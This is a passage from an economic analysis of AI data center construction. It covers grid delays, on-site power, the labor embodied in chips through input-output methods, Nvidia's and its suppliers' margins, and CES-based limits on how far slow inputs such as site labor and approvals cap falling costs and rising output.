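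However, Newkirk and colleagues count the full rent as a loss, as if the owner already had the chips. Under the assumptions used above, an owner who hasn't bought them loses only about 60% of the rent, or $1.44 an hour. In the median location, solar and the grid cost the same when an hour of chip time is worth $1.61. At $1.44, the grid would cost less than solar in more than half of the locations.

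Other simplifications make grid power look better than it is. The model leaves out the cost of upgrading the network for a large new user, and it values computing at the market rent, although an AI company may value its own computing more highly. The waiting times are also uncertain, because they come from power plants applying to join the grid rather than from data centers.

### Moving away or generating power on site

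Builders can avoid the slowest places, and local bans seem to have stopped few projects so far. SemiAnalysis checked about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in areas with moratoriums and found that only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. About 38 gigawatts should come online in 2027. Many bans don't apply to a project's site, permit or timing. Boise, for example, banned new "mega data centers" in November when it had no applications for them, Greenwood notes.

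Forecasts of delays from all causes have been more pessimistic. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the 140 projects due that year to be delayed, because of power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), SemiAnalysis disagrees with the gloomier claims and recommends checking each project's filings instead of repeating broad estimates.

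Developers are turning to smaller markets with more predictable power supplies, but Area Development warns that these places have fewer workers and suppliers. A builder who moves to get a faster grid connection may therefore have trouble finding electricians.

There may also be fewer places to move to. SemiAnalysis left out the halt on environmental permits in Texas, which had been one of the easiest states to build in. Projects due to open in 2027 probably got most of their permits before the recent bans, so the effect on later projects could be larger. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Data Center Watch says governments increasingly impose restrictions before anyone has proposed a project.

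The other way to avoid the wait is to generate power on site, which 56% of the developers surveyed by Farris and colleagues had explored. This adds $6 billion to $8 billion per gigawatt in capital costs, about what an owner loses from 8 to 15 months of delay. A power plant that brings the opening forward by more than that pays for itself, even before counting savings on grid electricity.

A private power plant needs its own approvals. Gas turbines require air permits, and solar panels take up a lot of land. Assuming panels average a quarter of their maximum output, supplying one gigawatt continuously takes at least 4 gigawatts of panels. Those panels would cover about 17,000 acres, or 26 square miles, at the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues use. They assume that developers can acquire such land without difficulty, but a county that objects to a data center may also object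 to its solar farm.

On-site power limits how much slow approvals can cost, because an owner can build a private plant instead of accepting a more expensive delay. Where such a plant is feasible and quick to build, the limit is about $6 billion to $8 billion per gigawatt, or 16–21% of the capital cost. Elsewhere, a year's delay costs 24–34% of the capital cost. Land and approvals together make up at most 3% of the budget. That share is about right for a site that gets its approvals on time, but it understates the burden by a factor of roughly 5 to 11 for a site that loses a year. When an owner builds a power plant to avoid the wait, the budget lists the expense under equipment, not approvals.

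## Tracing the labor inside purchased chips and equipment

On-site workers earn 3–5% of a data center's capital cost. The price of the equipment also covers embodied labor, the labor that suppliers and their own suppliers use to make it.

Prefabrication moves labor from the construction site to the factories that make the equipment. In Bontigui and colleagues' model, factories take over 7,500 hours of work per megawatt, which would shift up to $0.3 billion of wages per gigawatt from construction costs to equipment costs. A forecast that counts only site wages would omit this labor.

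### Direct and total labor shares

The direct labor share of a product is what the seller pays its own workers, divided by the product's price. The total labor share also includes the pay of workers at the seller's suppliers, their suppliers, and so on. A server assembler that buys nearly all its parts may have a direct share of a few percent and a much higher total share.

US industries spend an average of about 32% of the value of their output directly on labor, according to Highfill and Samuels (2026) in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*. Labor earns around two thirds of national income, and most of the difference is pay at suppliers. Every dollar that a final buyer spends eventually becomes somebody's income, so, leaving aside taxes and foreign trade, the average total labor share of an economy's products equals labor's share of its income.

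### The input-output method

Economists can use input-output tables to calculate total shares without interviewing every supplier. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

The calculation uses three sets of numbers:

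- *A* is a table of purchases. Each entry is the amount that one industry buys from another per dollar of its own output.
- *l* is a row of direct labor coefficients, the wages each industry pays per dollar of output.
- *λ* is a row of total labor shares, which the calculation has to find.

The total labor in a dollar of any product is the industry's own labor plus the total labor in everything it buys:

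*λ* = *l* + *λA*

Solving for *λ* gives

*λ* = *l*(*I* − *A*)^−1

Here *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Leontief inverse, (*I* − *A*)^−1, equals the sum *I* + *A* + *A*² + … (*Two Types of Tertiarization*, 2026). The first term represents the product itself, the second its inputs, the third the inputs of those inputs, and so on.

Suppose an economy has only two industries, chips and machines, with these invented figures:

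| Per dollar of output | Chips | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Purchases of machines | $0.40 | – |
| Purchases of chips | – | $0.25 |
| Owners' income | $0.40 | $0.35 |

For each dollar of chips, chipmakers pay their own workers 20 cents and spend 40 cents on machines. The machine makers pay 16 cents of that in wages and spend 10 cents on chips. Chipmakers pay 2 cents of that 10 cents in wages. The next round of purchases adds 1.6 cents in wages, and all later rounds together add 0.4 cents. The total labor share of chips is therefore 40%, twice the direct share.

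The Leontief inverse adds up all the rounds at once. Its entries are the output that each industry must produce for every dollar of goods that reaches a final buyer:

| Output needed | Per dollar of chips sold | Per dollar of machines sold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $1.11 | $0.28 |
| Machines | $0.44 | $1.11 |

Multiplying each entry by that industry's wage share and adding the results gives a total labor share of 40% for chips, the same as before (1.11 × 0.20 + 0.44 × 0.40 = 0.40), and 50% for machines (0.28 × 0.20 + 1.11 × 0.40 = 0.50).

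The method assumes that each industry always buys its inputs in the same proportions, so it describes the supply chain as it is now, not as it would be after AI had changed relative prices. The coefficients in *l* can also be hours instead of wages. This would matter for AI servers, because much of the assembly takes place in Mexico and Vietnam. An hour of work costs less there than in the United States, so a wage share understates how many people the chain employs.

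### Adding the suppliers' own buildings and machines

Ordinary input-output tables leave out much of the labor behind a chip. They record goods that an industry uses up in production, such as gases and chemicals. A lithography machine lasts for years, so statisticians count it as an investment and leave it out of *A*. Its cost ends up in the income of the chipmaker's owners, and the labor that went into building it isn't counted. This matters more for chips than for most products because chipmaking needs a lot of expensive equipment.

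*Feasible Sets and the Transformation of Values* (2026) accounts for the buildings and machines that wear out in production by adding a second table, *D*, and using *A* + *D* in the calculation instead of *A*. In the two-industry example, suppose chipmakers also wear out 20 cents' worth of long-lived machines per dollar of output. The total labor share of chips then rises from 40% to 52%, although the chipmakers' own payroll hasn't changed.

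An expanding industry needs more than *A* + *D*, because it has to buy more machines than it wears out. If *K* is a table of the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate, the full requirement is *A* + *D* + *gK*. An industry that needs $1 of equipment per dollar of yearly output and grows by 30% a year must spend an extra 30 cents per dollar of output on new equipment. Labor at toolmakers and construction firms is therefore a larger part of the total in a fast-growing production loop than in a stable industry.

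### Where a dollar of server spending goes

In Bernstein's 2025 estimate, IT equipment accounts for 58% of the cost of a data center and Nvidia's AI chips for 39%, so the chips account for 67 cents of each dollar spent on IT equipment. Nvidia designs the chips but pays other companies to make them. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that foundries (companies such as TSMC that make chips for others), memory makers and toolmakers each receive roughly 3–4% of data center spending. With IT equipment at 58% of the total, each group's share equals roughly 5 to 7 cents per dollar of IT equipment.

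NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) of 74.8%. Operating expenses, which include engineers' pay, were $9.2 billion, or 8% of revenue. That left an operating profit of 67% of revenue. The table applies these margins to Bernstein's breakdown.

| Recipient | Cents per dollar of IT equipment |
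|---|---|
| Nvidia's operating profit | 45 |
| Nvidia's engineers and other operating expenses | 5 |
| Foundries | 6 |
| Memory makers | 6 |
| Other suppliers of parts and work for the AI chips | 5 |
| Networking, other processors, storage and the rest | 33 |

The toolmakers have no line of their own because foundries and memory makers pay them out of the money they receive.

A separate estimate of one chip's production cost supports the small amounts for suppliers. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900 of this and packaging for $1,100. The processor, the part that needs the most advanced fab, accounts for less than 15% of the production cost. Epoch AI puts the gross margin on the chip at about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. Memory would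 then be 9% of the price, or about 6 cents of each dollar of IT equipment, the same as in the table. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's margins are probably lower, because it sells most of these chips inside larger systems.

Memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Some of this increase reflects more memory per chip, which takes more work to produce, but some reflects scarcity. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly binding constraint and notes that Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the broader category of memory that includes it. When a shortage lets two companies charge more, their revenue rises without more work.

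The last line of the table is the hardest to trace. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that a server rack contains thousands of cheaper components, and that assemblers work in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centers, such as Mexico.

### Fab construction at the end of the chain

Only a small part of this dollar reaches the workers who build fabs. Foundries and memory makers together receive about 12 cents. TSMC's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.8 billion, or 30% of its $46.7 billion revenue, according to 张's article *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* on a Chinese financial news site. If memory makers invest at the same rate, 3.6 of the 12 cents go to new fabs and their tools. Construction labor is 3–5% of the cost of a fab in Taiwan and 9–12% in the United States, so the workers receive between 0.1 and 0.4 cents.

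At $26 billion of IT equipment per gigawatt, that comes to roughly $30 million to $110 million, less than a tenth of the $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion spent on labor at the data center itself.

Bernstein's figure for toolmakers implies a higher amount. If toolmakers receive 6 cents, chipmakers spend half of their AI revenue on tools alone, far more than TSMC's accounts suggest. Bernstein may be counting all the tools needed to add capacity for a gigawatt of new chips. On that basis, fab construction labor could reach 1.1 cents in the United States, or almost $300 million per gigawatt. TSMC's current investment is itself unusually high, because the company is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once instead of its normal four or five.

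Suppliers and workers who receive a small share of the total cost can still be indispensable. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of weak points in the AI supply chain, gives the example of a metal that makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost but comes almost entirely from one country. Fab builders are less scarce than this metal, but a shortage of them could delay a new fab.

### Removing suppliers' profits

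Part of a server's price is Nvidia's profit, which is neither labor nor a physical requirement for production. If Nvidia halved its prices, the same workers and machines could produce the same servers, but every other input would make up a larger share of the cost.

In the earlier round-number estimate, $1.5 billion of site labor was 3.4% of the cost of a $44 billion data center. If half of the $30 billion IT bill is suppliers' profit, excluding that profit lowers the total to $29 billion and raises labor's share to 5.2%.

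Reported margins suggest that about half of spending on IT equipment is profit. Nvidia's operating profit is 45 cents of each dollar spent. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter of 2026, so if foundries receive 6 cents of that dollar, about 3.5 cents is profit. The two companies' profits alone total 48.5 cents. Removing those profits from the reference budget lowers the total from $38 billion to about $25 billion per gigawatt and raises site labor's share from 3–5% to 5–7%.

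Operating profit is a better measure for this purpose than gross profit, which includes the money used to pay chip designers. But removing all operating profit goes too far. TSMC's owners wouldn't have paid for fabs without expecting a return, so some of its profit is a cost of having fabs. Nvidia, by contrast, owns few factories, and most of its profit probably reflects its strong market position.

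That position could weaken. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Bernstein calculates that if AI chips carried margins of around 50%, as some custom designs do, the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks. Site labor's share of each project would also rise by about 19%, with no increase in hours worked.

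### The labor share of the whole chain

The total labor share of AI's supply chain, from chip design to electricity, may be the most important unknown in a forecast of AI growth. If AI services came to make up most of the economy and their supply chain still needed a lot of human work, growth would slow as workers became scarce. The size of the workforce would no longer limit output if the chain needed hardly any human work. Land once limited growth in a similar way. Preindustrial economies depended on it for food, fodder and firewood, and coal helped free them from that limit.

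Unlike most questions about AI and growth, how much labor goes into purchased chips and equipment is a question about the present, so answering it doesn't require predicting what AI will be able to do. Different researchers could study chip design, fabs, toolmakers and power plants separately. But there still seems to be no serious published estimate for the whole chain, and the closest substitutes measure something else.

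*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) sets the labor share of the AI sector at 66%. It starts from national accounts for the United States, 15 European countries and China, where labor's share of income is 1.8 to 8.3 percentage points lower in information and communication industries than in the economy as a whole. But these accounts measure labor's share of income within those industries, most of which have little to do with AI chips. Nvidia's operating profit is more than eight times its operating expenses, so labor's share of its income must be far below 66%.

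Labor accounted for 32.9% of the cost of output in US semiconductor and component manufacturing in 2023, or $32 billion of $97.4 billion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Share for Manufacturing* (2026). However, Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2026 exceeded this industry's output in all of 2024, so the statistic doesn't describe the AI chips that Nvidia sells, most of which come from Taiwan. The share also moves too much to extrapolate. It fell from 36.5% in 1987 to 18.1% in 2011, then jumped to 27.6% in a single year. Factories don't change that quickly, so prices, profits or the classification of companies probably explain much of the jump.

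Other studies trace parts of the supply chain for different purposes. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) applies an input-output model to data centers, but it measures their contribution to the US economy, and much of the labor that goes into a server is done abroad. Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) treats AI as a separate economy that imports electricity, computing hardware and maintenance from the human one. Estimating the total labor share would require working out how much labor those imports contain.

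*The AI Industrial Explosion* comes closest to calculating the total labor share for computers or chips. It combines official US tables for 398 sectors with data on each sector's equipment and buildings, then estimates how fast the economy could grow if computing and robots replaced all human labor. The same data would give the total labor share if human labor were left in the calculation.

The result would still be rough. Binder notes that the latest detailed US tables cover 2017, before the AI boom. The OECD's tables run to 2022 and cover 80 economies, which helps trace the labor in imported servers, but they divide each economy into only 50 industries. One of these industries combines AI chips with phones and other electronics, whose makers earn much lower margins.

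Until someone does this work, we can roughly estimate the labor share of a dollar spent on IT equipment by breaking that dollar down. Nvidia's and TSMC's operating profits contain no labor. We can count all of Nvidia's operating expenses as labor, though this slightly overstates the amount. For the rest, a high assumption is that labor makes up two thirds, the average for the whole economy. A low assumption is one third, because memory and networking suppliers also earn high margins.

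| Part of the dollar | Amount | Assumed labor share | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profits of Nvidia and TSMC | 48.5 cents | 0% | 0 cents |
| Nvidia's operating expenses | 5.3 cents | 100% | 5.3 cents |
| Everything else | 46.2 cents | 33–67% | 15.4–30.8 cents |
| Total | 100 cents | 21–36% | 20.7–36.1 cents |

Labor would then be 21–36% of the price of IT equipment, but 40–70% of what remains after subtracting the two companies' profits. Labor's share of the price is low largely because margins are high, so the low share is weak evidence that AI hardware needs few people.

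The estimate for the whole data center assumes that labor makes up half to two thirds of the facility's cost excluding land, since makers of chillers and switchgear have lower profit margins than Nvidia. Total labor then comes to $11 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt, or 29–44% of the capital cost. Workers on site receive only about a tenth of that labor total.

### Office work and manual work

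Some of this labor can be automated sooner than the rest. Chip design, software, purchasing and accounting take place mainly on computers, where AI already does much of the work. Machining parts, assembling racks and repairing fab tools require manual workers or robots that can replace them.

The input-output method can separate office labor from manual labor. Splitting *l* into a row for office wages and a row for manual wages, then multiplying each by the Leontief inverse, gives two total shares that add up to *λ*. In the two-industry example, suppose manual workers receive 8 of the 20 cents that chipmakers pay in wages and 25 of the 40 cents that machine makers pay. Manual work is then 40% of the chipmakers' own payroll but half of all the labor in a chip, because manual workers receive a larger share of wages at the machine makers.

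Official data don't divide workers in this way. The US accounts that Highfill and Samuels use separate workers with a bachelor's degree from those without one, but a technician who repairs lithography machines may have a degree and an office clerk may not. Highfill and Samuels find that in 2022 and 2023 labor's share fell more in industries that use AI heavily than in other industries, both for workers with degrees and for those without. These industries use AI rather than supply it, and the result doesn't show that AI caused the decline.

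Assuming half of all the labor that goes into a data center is manual, manual labor makes up about 15–22% of the capital cost, several times the 3–5% for site labor. Factory work should be easier to automate than construction, because a factory repeats the same task in the same place, while a construction crew faces a different layout on every site. Treating all manual labor as slow to automate would therefore be too pessimistic.

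Robots would also be cheap compared with the workers they replaced. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 humanoid robot working almost around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks if it replaced labor that costs $30 an hour. Current models cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and lack the necessary dexterity. But even at $300,000, a robot that could do the work would pay for itself in about 14 months, so price is a smaller obstacle than ability and the time needed to build enough robots.

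## Turning a cost share into a limit on cost and output

On-site labor is 3–5% of a data center's capital cost, and all the labor in its supply chain is perhaps 29–44%. Suppose AI made everything nearly free except one of these slow inputs, with a 5% share of the cost. The factor by which data centers could become cheaper would then differ 20-fold from the factor by which the world could build more of them. A company with enough money can hire electricians away from other work, but a whole economy can't employ more electricians than it has.

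Both answers depend on the slow input's current share of cost, *s*, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when builders must use inputs in fixed proportions.

### The cost limit and the output limit

Economists often use a formula in which the elasticity is the same at all prices, known as a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Let *w* be the price of the slow input and *p* the price of everything else, both relative to today, so that each starts at 1. The cost of a data center relative to today is then

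*c* = (*s* × *w*^(1−σ) + (1 − *s*) × *p*^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 this is just a weighted average of the two prices. Now let *p* fall to zero while *w* stays at 1. If σ is below 1, the second term disappears and *c* falls to *s*^(1/(1−σ)). So the cost can fall at most by a factor of

cost limit = *s*^(−1/(1−σ))

With a 5% share, cost can fall at most 20-fold at σ = 0, because builders still have to pay the original 5%. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 400-fold, because builders use the free inputs to save on the slow one, and each data center needs only a twentieth as much of it as before. That reduces the 5% to 0.25%, or 1/400 of the original cost.

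The other question concerns quantities. Let *S* be the amount of the slow input and *F* the amount of everything else, again relative to today. The same technology gives an output of

*Y* = (*s* × *S*^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1 − *s*) × *F*^(−(1−σ)/σ))^(−σ/(1−σ))

If *S* stays at 1 while *F* grows without limit, the second term disappears again, and output can rise at most by a factor of

output limit = *s*^(−σ/(1−σ))

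At σ = 0 the formula for *Y* becomes the smaller of *S* and *F*, so output can't rise, however small the share. A campus that needs 5,000 electricians still needs all of them if its chips are free. At σ = 0.5, each data center can make do with a twentieth of the slow input, so the same supply is enough for 20 times as many.

| Elasticity (σ) | Cost falls at most | Output rises at most |
|---|---|---|
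| 0 | 20 times | no rise |
| 0.1 | 28 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 | 72 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 400 times | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 3.2 million times | 160,000 times |

The cost limit is always 1/*s* times the output limit. If everything else becomes free, a builder who used to spend 5% of a budget on the slow input can spend the whole budget on it and buy 20 times as much, but only if that much is available at the old price.

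A small cost share is therefore reassuring only if builders can get more of the slow input from elsewhere or replace it. They can now do some of both by hiring workers from other states and buying prefabricated modules. But if data centers already employed most of the country's electricians, a company that outbid its rivals would open its own site sooner but delay theirs, and total output would hardly change.

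With σ = 0.8, the formula eventually gives results that aren't believable, such as a campus wired by a tiny fraction of one electrician. Studies measure elasticities over modest price changes, and the same values may not hold after one input has become a million times cheaper than another.

The next table applies both formulas to the shares estimated for data centers and fabs, using values near the middle of each range.

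| Slow input | Share | Cost limit, σ = 0 | Cost limit, σ = 0.3 | Cost limit, σ = 0.5 | Output limit, σ = 0.3 | Output limit, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site labor, land and approvals, data center | 7% | 14 | 45 | 204 | 3.1 | 14 |
| Site labor, US fab | 10% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 2.7 | 10 |
| All manual labor, data center | 18% | 5.6 | 12 | 31 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| All labor, data center | 36% | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

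Which inputs are counted as slow matters about as much as the elasticity. The cost limit is 14, even with fixed proportions, if only on-site work resists automation, but less than 3 if no labor anywhere in the supply chain becomes more productive.

The limits for data centers apply to gigawatts of capacity. If better chips double the computing a gigawatt can do, both limits double when measured in computing. The output limit also rises in proportion to the supply of slow inputs. With twice the electricians, land and approvals, the industry could build twice as much at any elasticity, so the number of workers who could retrain or move matters as much as the cost share.

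### How the limit approaches

Prices don't fall to zero overnight. Suppose that σ = 0, slow inputs are 5% of the cost, and the price of everything else halves every two years. After ten years the other inputs are 32 times cheaper, but the data center isn't:

0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 32 = 0.080

The cost has fallen by a factor of about 12.5, and slow inputs now account for 63% of it (0.05 ÷ 0.080).

This assumes that site workers' wages stay the same, which is unlikely when the rest of the economy is improving so quickly. The Baumol effect and competition between builders would both raise their pay. The last two columns assume that the price of slow inputs rises by 5% a year.

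| Year | Cost has fallen, steady price | Slow share | Cost has fallen, price rising 5% a year | Slow share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5% | – | 5% |
| 4 | 3.5 times | 17% | 3.4 times | 20% |
| 8 | 9.1 times | 46% | 7.5 times | 55% |
| 10 | 12.5 times | 63% | 9.0 times | 73% |
| 12 | 15.4 times | 77% | 9.6 times | 86% |
| 20 | 19.6 times | 98% | 7.5 times | 99% |

Rising wages make hardly any difference for the first four years, so a forecast based only on those years would miss their later effect. By year 12, rising wages have stopped data center costs from falling, and after that costs rise. By year 20, data centers cost as much as they did in year 8, even though the other inputs are 64 times cheaper than in year 8.

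The elasticity matters less over ten years than the limits suggest. At σ = 0.5 and with steady wages, the cost falls by a factor of 21 in ten years instead of 12.5, even though the limit is 400 rather than 20. Other inputs would have to become far cheaper than they do in a decade for the cost to fall most of the way to the limit of 400.

The output limit can take effect much sooner. If the supply of slow inputs is fixed and the quantity of everything else doubles every two years, then at σ = 0.3 output reaches 2.8 times its starting level after four years, against a limit of 3.6 times. At σ = 0.5 it reaches 12.5 times its starting level after ten years, against a limit of 20 times. A low elasticity could therefore matter within a few years for an industry that is expanding fast with a fixed workforce.

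### Why a share predicts only small changes

Under Hulten's theorem, the effect of a small change depends on an input's share and not on the elasticity σ. If the price of everything except slow inputs falls by 1%, a data center becomes about 0.95% cheaper whether σ is 0 or 0.8, because the builder would save very little by changing the mix of inputs.

But the shares themselves move. In the two-input case, a 1% fall in the price of everything else raises the slow share by about

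(1 − σ) × *s* × (1 − *s*)

percentage points. At σ = 0 and a share of 5%, that is 0.05 points, which is easy to overlook. At a share of 50% it is 0.25 points, five times as much. The slow share therefore creeps up at first, then climbs quickly, and slows down again as it nears 100%.

In the example above, someone who kept using today's shares would predict that costs fall by a factor of 27 in ten years (32^0.95), but with fixed proportions they fall by a factor of 12.5. Over 20 years, the same method predicts a fall by a factor of more than 700 instead of 20. Assuming constant shares is correct only if σ = 1.

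Shares can also understate the damage from a shortage. Suppose an input has a 5% share and σ = 0.5. If builders lose half their supply of it, output falls by 4.8%, compared with 3.4% if the share stayed constant. If they lose nine tenths, output falls by 31%, compared with 11%. With fixed proportions, losing half the supply cuts output in half.

Baqaee and Farhi extend Hulten's theorem to such large changes by accounting for elasticities, links between industries, and returns to scale (how much output grows when a producer uses more of every input). The formulas here leave out the last two. They treat the whole supply chain as a single producer with one elasticity, whereas a real fab may be able to replace one input easily and another not at all.

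### What economists know about the elasticities

Most of the evidence concerns capital and labor. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) uses US data on 61 private industries from 1987 to 2021 to compare 12 versions of a model with capital, labor and purchased inputs. In the two versions that fit the data best, the elasticity between capital and labor is between 0.42 and 0.48.

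Most other estimates of the elasticity are also below 1. Young cites a review by Gechert and colleagues, in which three quarters of 3,186 estimates from 121 studies were below 1. The review found signs that journals publish some results more readily than others, and correcting for this gave an elasticity of about 0.5. Jones and Tonetti cite the same review for an estimate of 0.3. Knoblach and colleagues, who reviewed only US studies, considered values between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible.

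At a share of 5%, raising the elasticity from 0.45 to 0.87 raises the output limit from 12 to about 500 million, so even a narrow range of elasticities can leave the limit almost completely undetermined. The lower elasticities are more useful because they give limits that could matter in practice.

All of these estimates rest on an assumption that researchers can't fully test with data. When wages rise relative to the price of machines and companies use more machines per worker, machines may replace workers easily, or replacement may be hard and new technology may have changed how much of each input companies need. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from prices and quantities alone. To separate them, Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labor and purchased inputs are unrelated to each other. He then relaxes the assumption while keeping the estimated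 elasticities, and his other results change little.

Young's low estimates of the elasticity also imply, oddly, that capital's productivity has fallen by about 1% a year since 1987. He calculates that the elasticity would have to exceed 1.38 for the productivity of both capital and labor to have grown over that period. He suggests that machines have taken over more tasks rather than become worse, so each task gets a smaller part of the total stock of machines.

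The evidence is much less settled for purchased inputs. In Young's best-fitting model, the elasticity of substitution between purchased inputs and a company's own capital and labor is zero, but in a model that fits almost as well, it is about 2.5. The difference matters for data centers because a prefabricated electrical room is a purchased input that replaces work on site. At an elasticity of 2.5, site labor would impose no limit, because builders could replace nearly all of it with modules as those became cheap. The engineering evidence suggests a value between the two, because factories can take over much of the site work but not all of it.

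The history of computers suggests that computing can't easily replace other inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If substitution were easy, companies should have spent a growing share of their money on computing. The share of US business income that pays for computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says that the computer on a desk has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive.

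This is good evidence that older kinds of computing complement other inputs. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI can do some tasks that used to need a person. The income data also date from 2024, so they don't include most of the recent spending on AI servers.

For land, the relevant elasticity measures how easily a developer can replace acres with taller buildings or denser racks. Economists don't seem to have estimated it for data centers, but the reference budget gives an idea of the incentive to build taller. Land costs $0.84 billion per gigawatt, so a second storey that halved the area needed would save $0.42 billion. It would be worth adding if it cost less than that, which is about a fifth of the $2 billion budget for the building and sitework. At the national average land price, it would save only $60 million, or 3% of that budget. In the most expensive counties of Northern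 Virginia, it would save $0.5 billion to $0.75 billion.

These savings are upper limits, because making a building taller doesn't reduce the land its substation needs. Still, they suggest that developers use a lot of land mainly because it is cheap and could use considerably less if its price rose several times over.

Denser racks save land even when land prices don't change, so they are a form of technical progress rather than substitution.

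Approvals don't fit the CES formula well, because a developer can't replace part of a zoning decision with more concrete. Instead, the developer can turn to an alternative at a fixed price, such as an on-site power plant, which limits the cost of waiting whatever the elasticity. A robot that could do an electrician's work would limit the cost of site labor in the same way. The formula leaves out such alternatives, so it can overstate how restrictive a slow input is in the long run.

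### Weak links that automation removes

Economists who study AI build that alternative into their models by dividing production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Aghion and colleagues assume that output needs every task, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. At any time, a fraction β of the tasks is automated, with machines spread evenly over those tasks and workers spread evenly over the rest.

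Labor's share of income rises as the economy accumulates machines, because automated goods become cheap and people spend proportionally less on them, but it falls as machines take over more tasks. The net effect depends on how quickly automation spreads, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't know enough to settle this.

The model also shows what happens to the output limit. If machines are unlimited and the workforce is fixed, the highest possible output is proportional to

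(1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ))

Halving the fraction of tasks that people still do, for example from 10% to 5%, multiplies this ceiling by 2 at σ = 0, by 2.7 at σ = 0.3 and by 4 at σ = 0.5. The ceiling rises even at σ = 0, where tasks are combined in fixed proportions, because the same workers concentrate on half as many tasks. The main objection to the pessimistic reading of the output limit is therefore that it assumes the list of slow tasks stays constant.

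If prefabrication moved 7,500 of the 24,000 hours of site work per megawatt into factories, for example, the same site crews could build 45% more capacity without working any faster. The factories would need more workers, so part of the labor shortage would move there unless machines did the work.

Jones and Tonetti use US data to estimate how much this process has mattered. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. They estimate that if machines had kept improving at that rate but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Capital's share of income would have fallen to nearly zero instead of reaching 42%, so further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth. The same mechanism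 appears in the table of falling costs, where chips keep getting cheaper but make up less and less of the total.

By their measure, the fraction of business tasks done by people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023. At σ = 0.3, this raises the ceiling about sixfold. They chose that value because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor already include the effect of machines taking over tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. The measure of automation is the weak point, because it relies on ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated in different decades. If automation happened half as fast as they estimated, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year, and the 87% can't be relied on.

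They also calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed. At σ = 0.3, unlimited software, which is about 2% of the economy, would raise GDP by about 0.9%. Unlimited office work, assumed to be a third of the economy, would raise it by a little under a fifth. If AI did all but 5% of tasks, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6, which is the output limit in the first table.

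These calculations leave everybody else in their old jobs, so the results are low. If people did all the tasks at the start, and those displaced from 95% of them could move to the remaining 5%, output could rise 72 times, the same as the cost limit, instead of 3.6 times. In practice, displaced programmers can't wire a substation next month, but some could after a few years of training. The right figure therefore lies between the two limits and moves towards the higher one over time.

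In their full simulations, Jones and Tonetti let workers move and let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. Whether machines end up doing every task or people keep 3% of them forever makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep 3% of tasks, it falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at their own tasks. For the next few decades, then, the speed of automation matters much more than whether a few tasks can never be automated.

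In the faster scenario, based on the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the dates are more useful for estimating how long the rise in growth takes than for predicting when it will happen.

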